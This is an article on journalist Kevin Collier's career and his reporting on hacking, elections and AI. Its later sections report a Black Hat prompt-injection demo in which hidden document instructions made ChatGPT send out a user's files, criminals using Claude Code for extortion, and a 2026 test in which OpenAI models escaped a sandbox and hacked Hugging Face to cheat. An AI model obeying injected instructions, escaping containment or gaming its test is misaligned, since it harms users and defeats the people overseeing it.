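# Kevin Collier: a cybersecurity reporter's career and his coverage of AI

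## From ESPN The Magazine to CNN and Fortune, up to March 2020

Kevin Collier is an American journalist who covers cybersecurity, privacy and technology policy for NBC News, which hired him in April 2020. Before that he wrote for seven other outlets, at first mostly about internet politics and, from 2016, mostly about hacking.

Collier's beat, the subject he covers continuously, is cybersecurity. The trade site CyberScoop lists cybercrime, software defects and ransomware as topics covered by its reporter Matt Kapko. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and a vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to break in. At general news outlets, the beat also includes election security, government spying and leaks of stolen documents. Evidence is the hard part, because reporters almost never see a break-in happen. They have to rely on people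 with a stake in what gets reported: security companies that sell protection, officials and sometimes the hackers themselves.

### From internet politics to hacking

The short biographies of Collier differ mostly in which jobs they omit. Roush (2020), in *NBC News hires Collier for biz/media/tech team*, lists four years as a senior reporter at ESPN The Magazine, four at the Daily Dot, then BuzzFeed News and CNN, but omits Vocativ, the Daily Beast and Fortune. The biography *Kevin Collier* on the Daily Dot, a news site about life online, includes Vocativ and BuzzFeed but not ESPN, CNN or Fortune. Roush gives no dates for the ESPN job, which probably came before the Daily Dot.

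Collier began contributing to the Daily Dot in August 2011. He joined full time around January 2012, as he recalled later that year in *Looking back on the legacy of SOPA*, and left in March 2016 as senior politics reporter. He joined during the fight over the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill that many websites saw as a threat to their existence. On 18 January 2012 Reddit, Wikipedia and thousands of smaller sites shut down or put up protest pages, and two days later the bill and its Senate counterpart were shelved. Collier sympathised with the protesters in his coverage. When the European Parliament voted down an anti-counterfeiting treaty that July, he called it "yet another resounding victory for the Internet". But he also listed defeats, including a Russian censorship law that passed despite a similar blackout, and warned that the signatures on a much-shared Declaration of Internet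 Freedom guaranteed nothing.

His later Daily Dot stories covered similar subjects: an August 2012 vote in Brazil on an internet bill of rights, President Obama's April 2013 promise to veto a cybersecurity bill, and the protest against online surveillance that Collier previewed in *The biggest Internet protest in history is coming this Independence Day* (2013). These stories already dealt with cybersecurity, but mainly as a subject of proposed legislation in Congress that activists feared would harm privacy.

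By July 2016, Collier was senior privacy and security reporter at Vocativ, a news site. That summer, an online persona calling itself Guccifer 2.0 took credit for stealing files from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body. It claimed to be Romanian and offered documents to reporters. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, ran the persona. Collier exchanged emails with it and gave them to the security company ThreatConnect, which published its findings in *Guccifer 2.0* (2016).

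ThreatConnect's analysts started with the email's header, the routing information that travels with a message. Guccifer 2.0 had used a free AOL account, and AOL had recorded the internet address of the machine that logged in. The address belonged to a French hosting company. The services running on the machine suggested a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Its encryption key had the same fingerprint as the keys on six neighbouring machines, one of which had hosted a web address belonging to Elite VPN, a service based in Russia. The analysts opened an account with Elite VPN and found the same fingerprint on every French server it offered. Elite VPN did not offer customers the internet address in Collier's email, so whoever used it had access that ordinary subscribers did not.

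This was good evidence about the VPN but weaker evidence about the person using it, since a Russian service can have foreign customers. ThreatConnect could not establish that Guccifer 2.0 alone used the IP address. It became more confident when Joe Uchill, a reporter at The Hill, supplied a second email, sent from the same address more than a week after the first. The analysts also doubted that a skilled hacker would pick a webmail provider that reveals the sender's address, and guessed that they were dealing with propagandists. Mic's *BuzzFeed hires 2 to build out cybersecurity, AI coverage* later summarized Collier's finding as Guccifer 2.0 being "both Russian and not really a hacker".

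### The missing audit

Vocativ laid off its whole editorial staff to concentrate on video, and in the summer of 2017 Collier wrote for the Daily Beast, which lists two stories under his name. *DHS Never Ran Audit to See if Votes Were Hacked* appeared on 20 June. The other, published on 1 August, is a light piece about a robot, built by hackers from hardware-store parts, that can open a safe in under an hour.

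In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published a report on Russia's interference in the presidential election. It included an assessment by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that the systems Russian hackers had targeted were not the kind that count votes. Collier asked DHS whether it had conducted an audit, and a spokesperson said it had not. DHS had offered states security services before the election, but it had not verified the vote counts or the machines that produced them. Susan Greenhalgh of Verified Voting, an election integrity nonprofit, told Collier that the public and lawmakers assumed there had been an investigation, and called the DHS assessment "a very carefully parsed sentence".

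The states could not fill the gap either. Only about half of them used the paper records that a proper audit needs. Georgia, then in the middle of the most expensive House race in history, did no audits and had turned down the department's offer to test its systems for vulnerabilities.

Collier wrote that there was no known evidence of any foreign attempt to change votes, and later findings support this. The Duke Chronicle's *DHS investigation finds no evidence of 2016 election hacking in Durham* (2020) reported that DHS did eventually examine one county's equipment. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Efforts Against Election Infrastructure*, which drew on work from 2017 to 2019, has a section headed "No evidence of changed votes or manipulated vote tallies". Neither was the nationwide audit that Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had called for in Collier's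 article.

BuzzFeed News hired Collier soon afterwards as cybersecurity correspondent on its national security desk, most likely in August 2017. The site also announced that it had hired Davey Alba from Wired to cover artificial intelligence. Mic presented the two beats side by side.

### WikiLeaks and Guccifer 2.0

By the spring of 2018, the intelligence agencies had said with high confidence that the GRU used the Guccifer 2.0 persona and passed Democratic files to WikiLeaks, which Julian Assange founded to publish leaked documents. In March, The Daily Beast's *'Lone DNC Hacker' Guccifer 2.0 Slipped Up* had traced the persona to a GRU officer through a lapse in its tradecraft. Much less was public about what WikiLeaks knew. In August 2017, The New Yorker had described one relevant exchange without printing it in full. Collier obtained the full text and published it on 5 April 2018 in BuzzFeed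 News' *These Messages Show Julian Assange Talked About Seeking Hacked Files*.

The exchange took place on 12 August 2016. Emma Best, a freelance journalist and archivist, had answered Guccifer 2.0's public call for journalists who wanted files from the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's fundraising arm for House races. Best wondered about hosting them on archive.org, a nonprofit digital library. The persona replied that it was going to send a large trove to WikiLeaks. Best passed this on to the WikiLeaks Twitter account, which sent back seven messages between 8:43 and 9:18 p.m. Eastern time.

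The first two messages asked Best to leave the conversation to WikiLeaks and Guccifer 2.0, and not to "dump the docs", which they said archive.org would delete anyway. Half an hour later, the account explained why. It wrote that a release has less impact if people cannot search the files while the news is fresh. Only a few organisations have the technical staff to go through unsearchable files, it said, and the rest assume that the best material has already been taken. Other outlets would also "take a stupid initial angle", which the account mimicked as "Possibly russians who knows blah blah blah", and so contaminate the whole release. The last message asked Best, "in that regretable event", to act as WikiLeaks' agent in return for credit and promotion.

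Best did not agree to be an agent but dropped the matter with both sides. At 10:16, Guccifer 2.0 tweeted about giving the documents to WikiLeaks.

Only the messages that Best received in this conversation survive. Best had deleted all the direct messages after noticing that someone was trying to break into the account, but later found the emails that Twitter sends when a message arrives. Twitter does not send these emails for messages that a user writes, so Collier had to rely on Best's word for the other side of the conversation and for the refusal to be an agent. A lawyer for WikiLeaks did not answer Collier's request for comment.

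The article's main charge concerns Assange's conduct after the murder of Seth Rich, which Collier called "deliberate bad faith". Rich, a young DNC employee, was shot dead in Washington in July 2016, and the police concluded that it was a robbery gone wrong. Assange encouraged a conspiracy theory that Rich had been killed for leaking the party's emails to WikiLeaks. On 9 August, three days before the messages, he brought up the murder unprompted on Dutch television while talking about the risks that sources take, and WikiLeaks offered a reward for information about the killer. Two weeks after the messages, he spoke on Fox News of "a potential source" and would neither confirm nor deny that he meant Rich. Between the two appearances, WikiLeaks used its account to seek files privately from Guccifer 2.0 and to complain in advance that the press would mention Russians.

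The messages do not fully support that, partly because nobody outside WikiLeaks can be certain who wrote them. Collier acknowledged this in the article, writing that Assange was widely thought to be the account's main user and that Best believed the chats were "with him or his proxy". The headline names Assange without qualification.

The next day, in emptywheel's *What Did WikiLeaks Do with the DCCC Emails It Monopolized?* (2018), national security writer Marcy Wheeler discussed which files the messages were about. She thought the story added important details and that it mattered to show WikiLeaks coordinating directly with Guccifer 2.0. But the Rich theory is about the DNC emails, which WikiLeaks had published in July, and the August messages concerned the DCCC files. They show that WikiLeaks wanted those files from Guccifer 2.0, but they don't prove where it got the DNC emails. Wheeler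 also caught a clear mistake in Collier's story, which said Guccifer 2.0 had tweeted that it "had handed those documents over". The tweet was about doing so in the future.

The tense matters because WikiLeaks never released the DCCC files and may never have received them. Wheeler speculated that the real effect of warning Best off was to leave Guccifer 2.0 free to offer the files to Republican operatives one by one, compromising those who accepted. She also cautioned that she had inferred from the timing that Guccifer 2.0 was offering the DCCC files, since Best had said in 2017 that it was unclear what the offer was.

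BuzzFeed News corrected the article to say that material from Guccifer 2.0's blog had later appeared in both of WikiLeaks' big 2016 releases, the DNC emails and the emails of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. The first version had said this only of the Podesta emails. The correction slightly helps Collier's case, since it ties the persona to the DNC emails, which the Rich theory is about.

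Critics on the right raised a different objection. In *Does the Guccifer-WikiLeaks story exonerate Seth Rich?*, Gilmour recounted that Cassandra Fairbanks of the Gateway Pundit asked why WikiLeaks would need a go-between if it already had a line to Guccifer 2.0. Gilmour replied that the account had asked for an agent only in case the "regretable event" happened, and that it is hard to say more with half the conversation missing. WikiLeaks' defenders had a better point. An organisation that publishes leaks will naturally pursue a cache on offer, and WikiLeaks had a standing policy of never naming a source. That explains Assange's silence about Guccifer 2.0, but not why he volunteered the late Seth Rich's name.

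On 13 July 2018 the special counsel, Robert Mueller, indicted 12 GRU agents over the hacking, according to Wikipedia's *Guccifer 2.0*. The indictment turned a judgement by intelligence agencies, security companies and reporters into a criminal charge against particular people. It strengthened what was already the strongest part of Collier's story, that anyone dealing with Guccifer 2.0 was dealing with Russian intelligence. It remained as uncertain as before who was typing for WikiLeaks on 12 August.

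### CNN and Fortune

Collier had moved to CNN by May 2019, when he reported on ransomware in American local government (Collier, 2019). The Buffalo television station WKBW ran the report as *Crippling ransomware attacks targeting US cities on the rise* (2019). The security firm Recorded Future had counted at least 170 attacks on city, county and state systems since 2013. Ransomware complaints to the FBI fell from 2,673 in 2016 to 1,493 in 2018, but known attacks on local government rose from 38 in 2017 to 53 in 2018. An FBI agent explained that criminals had begun to choose victims with more money. Both counts are incomplete because many victims do not disclose attacks. Albany, the capital of New York State, had announced an attack that affected a few services such as marriage licences, but an officer of the police union told CNN that the force had been "crippled, essentially, for a whole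 day".

In October 2019 Collier reported on Voatz, a smartphone voting app that West Virginia used for overseas and military voters. A federal prosecutor had disclosed that the FBI was investigating an attempt to hack the app during the 2018 midterms. In *FBI investigating if attempted 2018 voting app hack was linked to Michigan*, Collier cited three people familiar with the matter who said the person responsible may have been a student looking for vulnerabilities as part of a University of Michigan election-security course. He used the case to explain a long-running dispute in the field: trying to break in is one of the best ways to find a flaw, but US law punishes unauthorised access severely whatever the motive.

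Voatz later objected to the coverage in *Behind the Scenes* (2021), a timeline of the pilot, complaining that media and activists had wrongly accused it of reporting a researcher to the FBI. Voatz said it had told West Virginia about the attempted attacks and the state had gone to law enforcement. Collier's article did include the state's referral. Any mistaken impression came partly from Voatz's chief executive, Nimit Sawhney, whom the article quoted as saying, "We stopped them, caught them and reported them to the authorities."

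Fortune's *Kevin Collier* page lists four articles between 28 January and 4 March 2020. The first, *New York Times reporter writing a bin Salman book was targeted* (2020), reported that the research group Citizen Lab had linked spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group to a text message sent to the reporter Ben Hubbard, and included the company's denial. NSO told Fortune that it had worked closely with Hubbard on his claims. The Times had agreed to keep those talks off the record but now considered itself released from that agreement. A Times spokesperson said NSO had seen only a screenshot of the message and never inspected the phone.

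A week later the Iowa Democratic caucuses, the first contest of the presidential race, broke down when local organisers could not report results through a new app. Rumours of hacking spread at once. In *Nevada Democrats dump app that caused Iowa's caucus meltdown* (2020), Collier called them baseless. The party had found that the app recorded the data correctly but passed on only part of it. He also reported that the party could have had DHS review the app beforehand but chose not to. Jessica Brandt of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which tracks election interference, told him that "the impression of insecurity can be just as damaging as insecurity itself".

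He was less careful with a poll. *Half of U.S. local government offices haven't upgraded their ransomware defenses* (2020) opens with half of officials saying that their office had done nothing to prepare over the past year. The Harris Poll surveyed 690 state and local government employees online for IBM (2020). Half of them had not seen any change in their employer's preparedness, which doesn't mean that their offices had done nothing. A clerk may not notice new backups, and an office that was already well defended may not need to change. The other figures are more reliable. One in six respondents had been through an attack at work, and more than a quarter had received no cybersecurity training.

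The last Fortune piece, *In a first, Chinese company publishes purported evidence of CIA hacks* (2020), covered a report in which the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese targets for more than a decade. Qihoo based the accusation on similarities between the intruders' tools and ones that WikiLeaks had exposed in 2017. Collier pointed out that the firm relied on those published tools and gave no new details of the intrusions. He thought this was probably deliberate, to avoid revealing how China detects American hackers.

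### Hackers as sources

While he was at BuzzFeed News, Collier explained how he handled such material to an audience at the CAR Conference, a meeting for data journalists. Yu wrote up the panel in *Staying secure while working with hackers and doing sensitive research*. Collier said that hackers had gone to jail for helping journalists with big stories, and that this had a chilling effect on others. He described his own approach to Guccifer 2.0 and urged scepticism. He advised reporters to treat a hacker like any other source and to ask for the technical details of exactly how the hacker got the information. If they could not follow the answer, he said, they should find an expert who is used to talking to the press.

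## At NBC News from April 2020 to the end of 2025: hacking, elections and the first AI stories

Roush reported on 6 April 2020 that NBC News had put Collier on its business, technology and media team. He was to cover national security, cybersecurity and disinformation, and to contribute to Vote Watch, the network's election team. The job combined the two subjects he had mostly written about since 2016, hacking and elections, and came seven months before a presidential election. His assigned subjects did not include AI, which had been a colleague's beat at BuzzFeed News.

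### Hospitals, schools and a water plant

At CNN and Fortune, Collier had written about ransomware mainly as a problem for local government. Over the last weekend of September 2020, a ransomware attack began taking down computer systems at Universal Health Services, a hospital chain with more than 400 locations, mostly in the US. On Monday 28 September, Collier reported that some of its hospitals had resorted to pen and paper for patient information, and that this appeared to be one of the largest medical cyberattacks in US history. KFF Health News' *Computer Systems Fail At Major Hospital System After Ransomware Attack* (2020) credits the story to him.

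Several people familiar with the situation described the failures, but only one source told NBC that the cause looked like ransomware, according to The Hill's *Hospital chain targeted in possibly one of the largest cyberattacks*. Later reporting supported that source's account. UHS had its systems back online by 12 October, about two weeks after the attack began. At that point, Senator Mark Warner was pressing the company for an explanation, and the HIPAA Journal's *Sen. Warner Seeks Answers about Suspected Universal Health Services Ransomware Attack* still used the word "suspected". The journal's later *Universal Health Services Ransomware Attack Cost $67 Million in 2020* dropped it.

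A month after Collier's story, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned hospitals of a credible threat from hackers. Charles Carmakal of the security company FireEye blamed an Eastern European gang, which FireEye tracked as UNC1878, and said it intended to attack hundreds more hospitals. KFF Health News quoted him calling the threat "the most significant cybersecurity threat we've ever seen in the United States". FireEye sold protection against such gangs, but Carmakal also said that ransomware had severely affected at least three hospitals in one day that week.

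Collier's other well-documented ransomware story from this period is NBC News' *Hackers are leaking children's data* (2021). By September 2021, ransomware gangs had published data from more than 1,200 American schools that year, according to a count that Brett Callow of the security company Emsisoft gave to NBC News. Collier went through the leaked data. One school district had followed the FBI's instructions and refused to pay, and the hackers then posted its spreadsheet "Basic student information" on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. The spreadsheet listed students' names, dates of birth, race, gender and Social Security numbers, as TechYes' *Go read this report about the horrifying leaks* recounted.

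Good backups didn't fully protect a school, because the gangs copied its files before locking its network and could threaten to publish the data even if the school restored its computers. The White House held a summit on the problem in August 2023. By then Emsisoft had counted at least 48 school districts hit that year, three more than in all of 2022, and all but ten had lost data to the attackers, Fortune (2023) reported. These figures can't be compared with Callow's 1,200, because a district may run dozens of schools, but they show that the attacks Collier had described in 2021 were still going on two years later.

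NBC also covered the security of water systems, though Government Technology doesn't say which reporter wrote the network's June 2021 story. Someone had used a former employee's username and password to get into the computers of a water treatment plant in the San Francisco Bay Area on 15 January. NBC reported that the hacker "tried to poison" the supply. Michael Sena, who ran the regional intelligence centre, confirmed the break-in but said, "No one tried to poison any of our water." He added that tampering with the treatment programs would be unlikely to poison many people.

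### AI hacking in August 2025

Available sources do not show exactly when Collier began reporting on AI. The earliest AI story that another site lists under his name is from December 2025, but it was probably not his first, since AI had already become part of his beat. NBC News ran two substantial stories on AI and hacking in August 2025. Other outlets credit both to the network without naming a reporter, so the stories are evidence of how NBC covered his beat, but not of what Collier wrote.

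According to the larger of the two stories, the era of AI hacking had arrived, and criminals, spies, researchers and corporate defenders had all recently begun to use AI tools. Its first example was a Russian campaign against Ukraine, described in OODA Loop's *Criminals, good guys and foreign spies*. Russian hackers sent Ukrainians phishing emails with an AI program attached. If installed, the program would search the computer for sensitive files and send them to Moscow. The Ukrainian government and several security companies had published technical reports on it in July. NBC described this as the first known case of Russian intelligence being caught using large language models to build malicious code.

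While it ran, this program used a language model to generate the commands for surveying the machine and stealing its data. Malware usually arrives with its commands already written, so generating them during the attack might let the program adapt to what it found. Nobody outside Russia knew whether the files it took were valuable.

Defenders were using AI too. Google was finding vulnerabilities with it, and the security company CrowdStrike was using it to help people who thought they had been hacked. A startup called Xbow had built an AI system that in June reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. HackerOne is a company through which outsiders report vulnerabilities to software makers, often for a reward. It has since given companies like Xbow a separate leaderboard from individual researchers.

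NBC qualified its claim by describing language models as "still error-prone" and saying that AI had not turned novices into expert hackers. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told NBC that she hadn't "seen anybody find something novel" with AI. She said it was "just kind of doing what we already know how to do", though she expected that to advance.

### Was the claim premature?

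Nathaniel Mott, a freelance writer, thought it was. In Tom's Hardware's *Report claims 'the era of AI hacking has arrived'*, he accepted that AI helped with some jobs, such as when North Korean operatives used it to write résumés and avoid suspicion after Western companies had hired them. But he argued that hackers were mostly using AI as a "force multiplier" to do more of the same work, and that it had found few interesting vulnerabilities by itself. He was also unimpressed by Adkins's prediction, since people had been promising since the 1960s that AI would soon overcome its limits.

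Mott's best evidence came from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer tool that is in more than 20 billion devices. Anyone can send the project a security report, and Stenberg or a colleague has to check it. In 2025 the project was receiving about two a week. Stenberg judged about 20% of them to be "AI slop", plausible-looking reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist. By early July only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine, a much lower share than in previous years.

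That works out at roughly fifty reports in half a year, of which about ten were slop and two or three were real. So Stenberg did not attribute most of the worthless reports to AI, although he may have missed some that were machine-written. The figures are good evidence that careless use of AI tools wastes defenders' time. They are much weaker evidence of what AI could do for a skilled team like Google's or Xbow's, because a free project receives reports from anyone who hopes for credit or a reward.

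Other results from that summer fit both views. Anthropic had quietly entered its AI model, Claude, in seven hacking competitions. Claude often finished in the top quarter and sometimes matched elite human teams on speed, but it fell well behind on the hardest problems, according to *Hacker, bodyguard, target* (Goldman, 2025). It could also lapse into philosophical rambling during long tasks.

Much of the disagreement is about what would count as an "era of AI hacking." NBC pointed to the many kinds of hackers who had started using AI, which Mott did not dispute. His standard was AI that worked with little human help and found things people had missed. By that standard he had a good case in August 2025, but the evidence began to change within weeks.

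The second NBC story that month covered a report from Anthropic about a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to extort at least 17 organisations. They included healthcare providers, a financial institution and a defence contractor, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Claude harnessed in data extortion scheme*. The hacker used Claude to choose vulnerable targets, write malware, steal data and sort through it. The hacker also used the model to work out how much money to demand and how best to word the extortion emails, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. Gizmodo reported that the campaign lasted more than three months and that the demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, though it was unclear how many victims paid.

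In this case, AI did work that had previously needed several people with different skills. The case is weaker as evidence because the account came from Anthropic, which declined to name all the victims. An AI company can see what its customers ask its models to do, so it can catch crimes that no outside security firm would notice. But it also has an interest in how dangerous, and how well policed, its product appears. Reporters on the beat now had to weigh the claims of AI companies as well as those of security firms.

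In October Adkins made a much stronger claim than she had in August. She wrote with the security experts Bruce Schneier and Gadi Evron that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication". Their examples included Xbow's more than 1,000 submissions and a government contest in which seven teams' AI systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. Most of this had happened by the time NBC published her caveat. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, though an agent can match an expert at finding familiar kinds of flaw without discovering a new kind.

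In November, Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into several. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that Anthropic considered this the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack.

Google gave the clearest answer to Mott on 11 May 2026, when it said it had stopped a criminal group from exploiting a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. The flaw let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, on a popular system administration tool. Google found evidence that the group had discovered the flaw with a large language model. "The era of AI-driven vulnerability and exploitation is already here," John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence arm,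 told O'Brien (2026) in *'It's here'*. NBC had said nearly the same thing nine months earlier. Google would not identify the tool, the group or the model, so outsiders could not verify much of its account. But a month before Google's announcement, Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos model to a small set of trusted organisations because it was so good at hacking, which made Google's account easier to believe.

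The advance that Mott expected to take a long time took less than a year, but he was closer to the truth about ordinary crime. According to researchers who spoke to Axios for *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), the barriers that had kept most criminals from adopting AI, including its cost and their lack of a reason to change tactics, were only starting to fall in July 2026. By then, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching, were approaching the hacking ability of the leading commercial models, and underground markets were selling AI models with their safeguards removed.

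His phrase "force multiplier" has also held up fairly well. Anthropic (2026) reviewed misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 and concluded that many commentators focused on AI developing new exploits, but that the greater risk came from attackers working faster and against more targets, with fewer resources. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a threat analyst with more than a decade's experience went further and rejected talk of a "cyber-apocalypse". The analyst argued that criminals have been automating their break-in attempts for decades and that AI continues that trend. This is a fair point about methods, but it offers limited comfort to the hospitals and schools in Collier's earlier stories, which were already losing to attackers who worked at human speed. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, told O'Brien that AI would eventually make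 such places safer by helping to repair their software, but that the world might be more dangerous in the meantime.

### Toys that talk

AI security also covers the failures of AI products. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, researchers from the security firm Zenity showed how an attacker could hide instructions in a document that made ChatGPT, once connected to a user's files, search them for sensitive information and send it to the attacker. The user did not have to click on anything. Goldman wrote that OpenAI fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

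Collier shared the byline with Jared Perlo and Savannah Sellers on *AI toys for kids talk about sex*, a December 2025 story about chatbot toys on sale for Christmas. NBC tested toys by talking to them, and no attacker was needed to make them fail. Miiloo, made by the Chinese company Miriat, explained how to light a match and how to sharpen a knife, including the angle of the blade. Tangermann reports in *An AI-Powered Toy Is Regaling Children With Chinese Communist Party Talking Points* that Miiloo also insisted that Taiwan was "an inalienable part of China" and called comparisons between President Xi Jinping and Winnie the Pooh "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful".

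The journalists heard the answers themselves, so the story has stronger evidence than most cybersecurity reporting. But chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a few alarming replies show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often a child would encounter the problem.

The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund published its second report on AI toys the same week. It found that Miko, a robot sold at Walmart and Target, often told children it would keep their secrets, although its maker's privacy policy allowed the company to share data with third parties. PIRG's first report, about a month earlier, had included a teddy bear called Kumma that discussed sex. OpenAI cut off the bear's maker, FoloToy, from its models and later let the company use a newer one. RJ Cross of PIRG told NBC that some toys that ran on OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI says that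 children under 13 should not use its models.

On 17 December Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to six toy companies, including FoloToy and Miko, asking what safeguards they had. The senators probably relied more on PIRG's work than on NBC's. The passages quoted in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025), from Blackburn's office, describe Kumma's conversations in detail but do not mention Miiloo, and its maker, Miriat, was not among the six companies.

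## In 2026: reporting on AI companies and his stated views on AI risk

In 2025, the AI stories on Collier's beat were mostly about how criminals and toy makers used models that other companies had built. In 2026, the stories focused more on the companies that built the models. These companies held back models they considered too dangerous to release, and one company lost control of its models during a test.

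### Withheld models and a test that got out

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its hacking ability, while OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. Both companies gave classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The news was hard for cybersecurity reporters to assess because few people outside Anthropic could examine Mythos.

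Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, suspected a commercial motive for withholding Mythos. The model is very expensive to run, and he thought Anthropic lacked the resources for a general release. Hinting at its abilities without proving them could also raise the company's valuation. Another company, Aisle, had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. That makes Mythos look less special, but also means that withholding one model would not keep the ability from attackers. Schneier called the truth "scary" because AI models in general were getting very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

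Collier returned from leave in August and asked for tips on subjects including "AI getting ornery". A serious example had come to light in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its most capable models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Unprecedented* that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI had reduced their guardrails for the test, which measured how well they could exploit a computer system. The models got onto the internet on their own and searched for secret information that would let them cheat.

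Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's hacking. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that talk of an AI acting on its own deflected criticism from the company, since "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Both have a point, because OpenAI's staff told the models to hack, but by the company's account nobody told them to hack Hugging Face. The word "ornery" is open to Cools's objection as well, since it attributes bad temper to the machine.

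### The experts outside the room

In September, Collier reported that security experts said AI companies were shutting them out of their safety plans. Others in the field had been making related complaints since at least June, when speakers at a panel broadly agreed that AI companies should not decide alone who gets models that can hack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast wanted an open, coordinated process, like the one the industry developed in the 1990s to disclose vulnerabilities. An executive order that week required a 30-day government review before labs could share new models with trusted partners. Amy Robertson of the defence contractor MITRE thought 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems, but not to build defences against them.

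The panel was mainly about access to models, but the July escape also raised the question of whether the companies knew how to contain what they were testing. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed security professionals who doubted the companies' containment methods and complained that there was no truly independent review. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, named familiar remedies, such as monitoring what agents do and limiting their permissions. Security engineers had good reason to feel left out, since keeping software within its permitted boundaries is a large part of their job, though many of them also work for companies that sell such controls.

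The AI companies have not publicly opposed outside help. OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories called on leading AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with money and training. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* pointed out that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. The letter showed agreement in principle, but it would not have settled the complaint in Collier's story.

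### The plush cat

In November Collier and Jared Perlo, who had written the 2025 toy story together, tested three more AI toys. The worst was the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised as offering "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that it told testers about mass killings and rape in the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, described a Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in graphic detail and defined gang rape. Tangermann also reports milder faults in other toys, which switched from English to Mandarin without explanation and had trouble spelling "apple".

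Few three-year-olds will ask about the Rohingya, and Tangermann later wrote that the cat "could be easily coaxed" into these descriptions, so the test is weak evidence of what a typical child would hear. It does show that the toy has no working filter for small children, however it is advertised, because the cat will define gang rape when asked.

After NBC contacted them, Walmart, Target and Macy's committed to pulling the cat from their online stores. That was a more direct result than the 2025 story seems to have had. Amazon, which had sold NBC the cat, did not respond and was still offering it on 17 November.

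About two weeks later Amazon removed some children's chatbot toys, including Contixo's. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported the company's statement that brands selling AI toys must get prior approval and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. NBC can claim only part of the credit, because PIRG had published a new report on AI toys, and on 23 November more than 150 organisations and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling them. PIRG said Amazon had removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC had identified, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). The campaign group Fairplay said Amazon had missed a few toys, and eBay had not done the same.

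### An attack on paper

Around 1 December, Collier reported, based on three sources, that an attack Anthropic had found on post-quantum encryption was theoretical. Post-quantum encryption is designed to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption in use today. Anthropic had published its papers late on Monday 30 November.

Two US government cryptography standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions but, as far as anyone knows, impractical in many hundreds of dimensions. Unreleased Claude models helped produce a quantum algorithm that could in theory solve such problems faster than any other known method.

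Otto (2026) explained in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that, in practice, the new method is far slower than existing attacks against the versions of the standards people use, and that those attacks are already much too slow to be useful. The newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. By comparison, the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

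Other reporting supports Collier's. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed the attack and that one called it a surprise "as a theoretical matter". Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic agreeing that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. The company had given drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication, so outsiders could check its assessment.

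The word "theoretical" describes the attack only as it stood that week. Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. The review group thought it reasonable to expect the attack to improve but left open whether improvements would ever make it practical. NIST, the government's standards agency, has already picked a backup, HQC, that uses different mathematics.

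### Opinions on Bluesky

Collier has stated his views on AI risk in posts on the social network Bluesky, where he is much blunter than a news story would allow. He sees "hysteria" in what he calls "AI hype-doomerism". "Doomerism" is a dismissive name for the belief that AI is likely to cause catastrophe or human extinction. By adding "hype", Collier links that belief to the selling of AI, much as Schneier did with Mythos.

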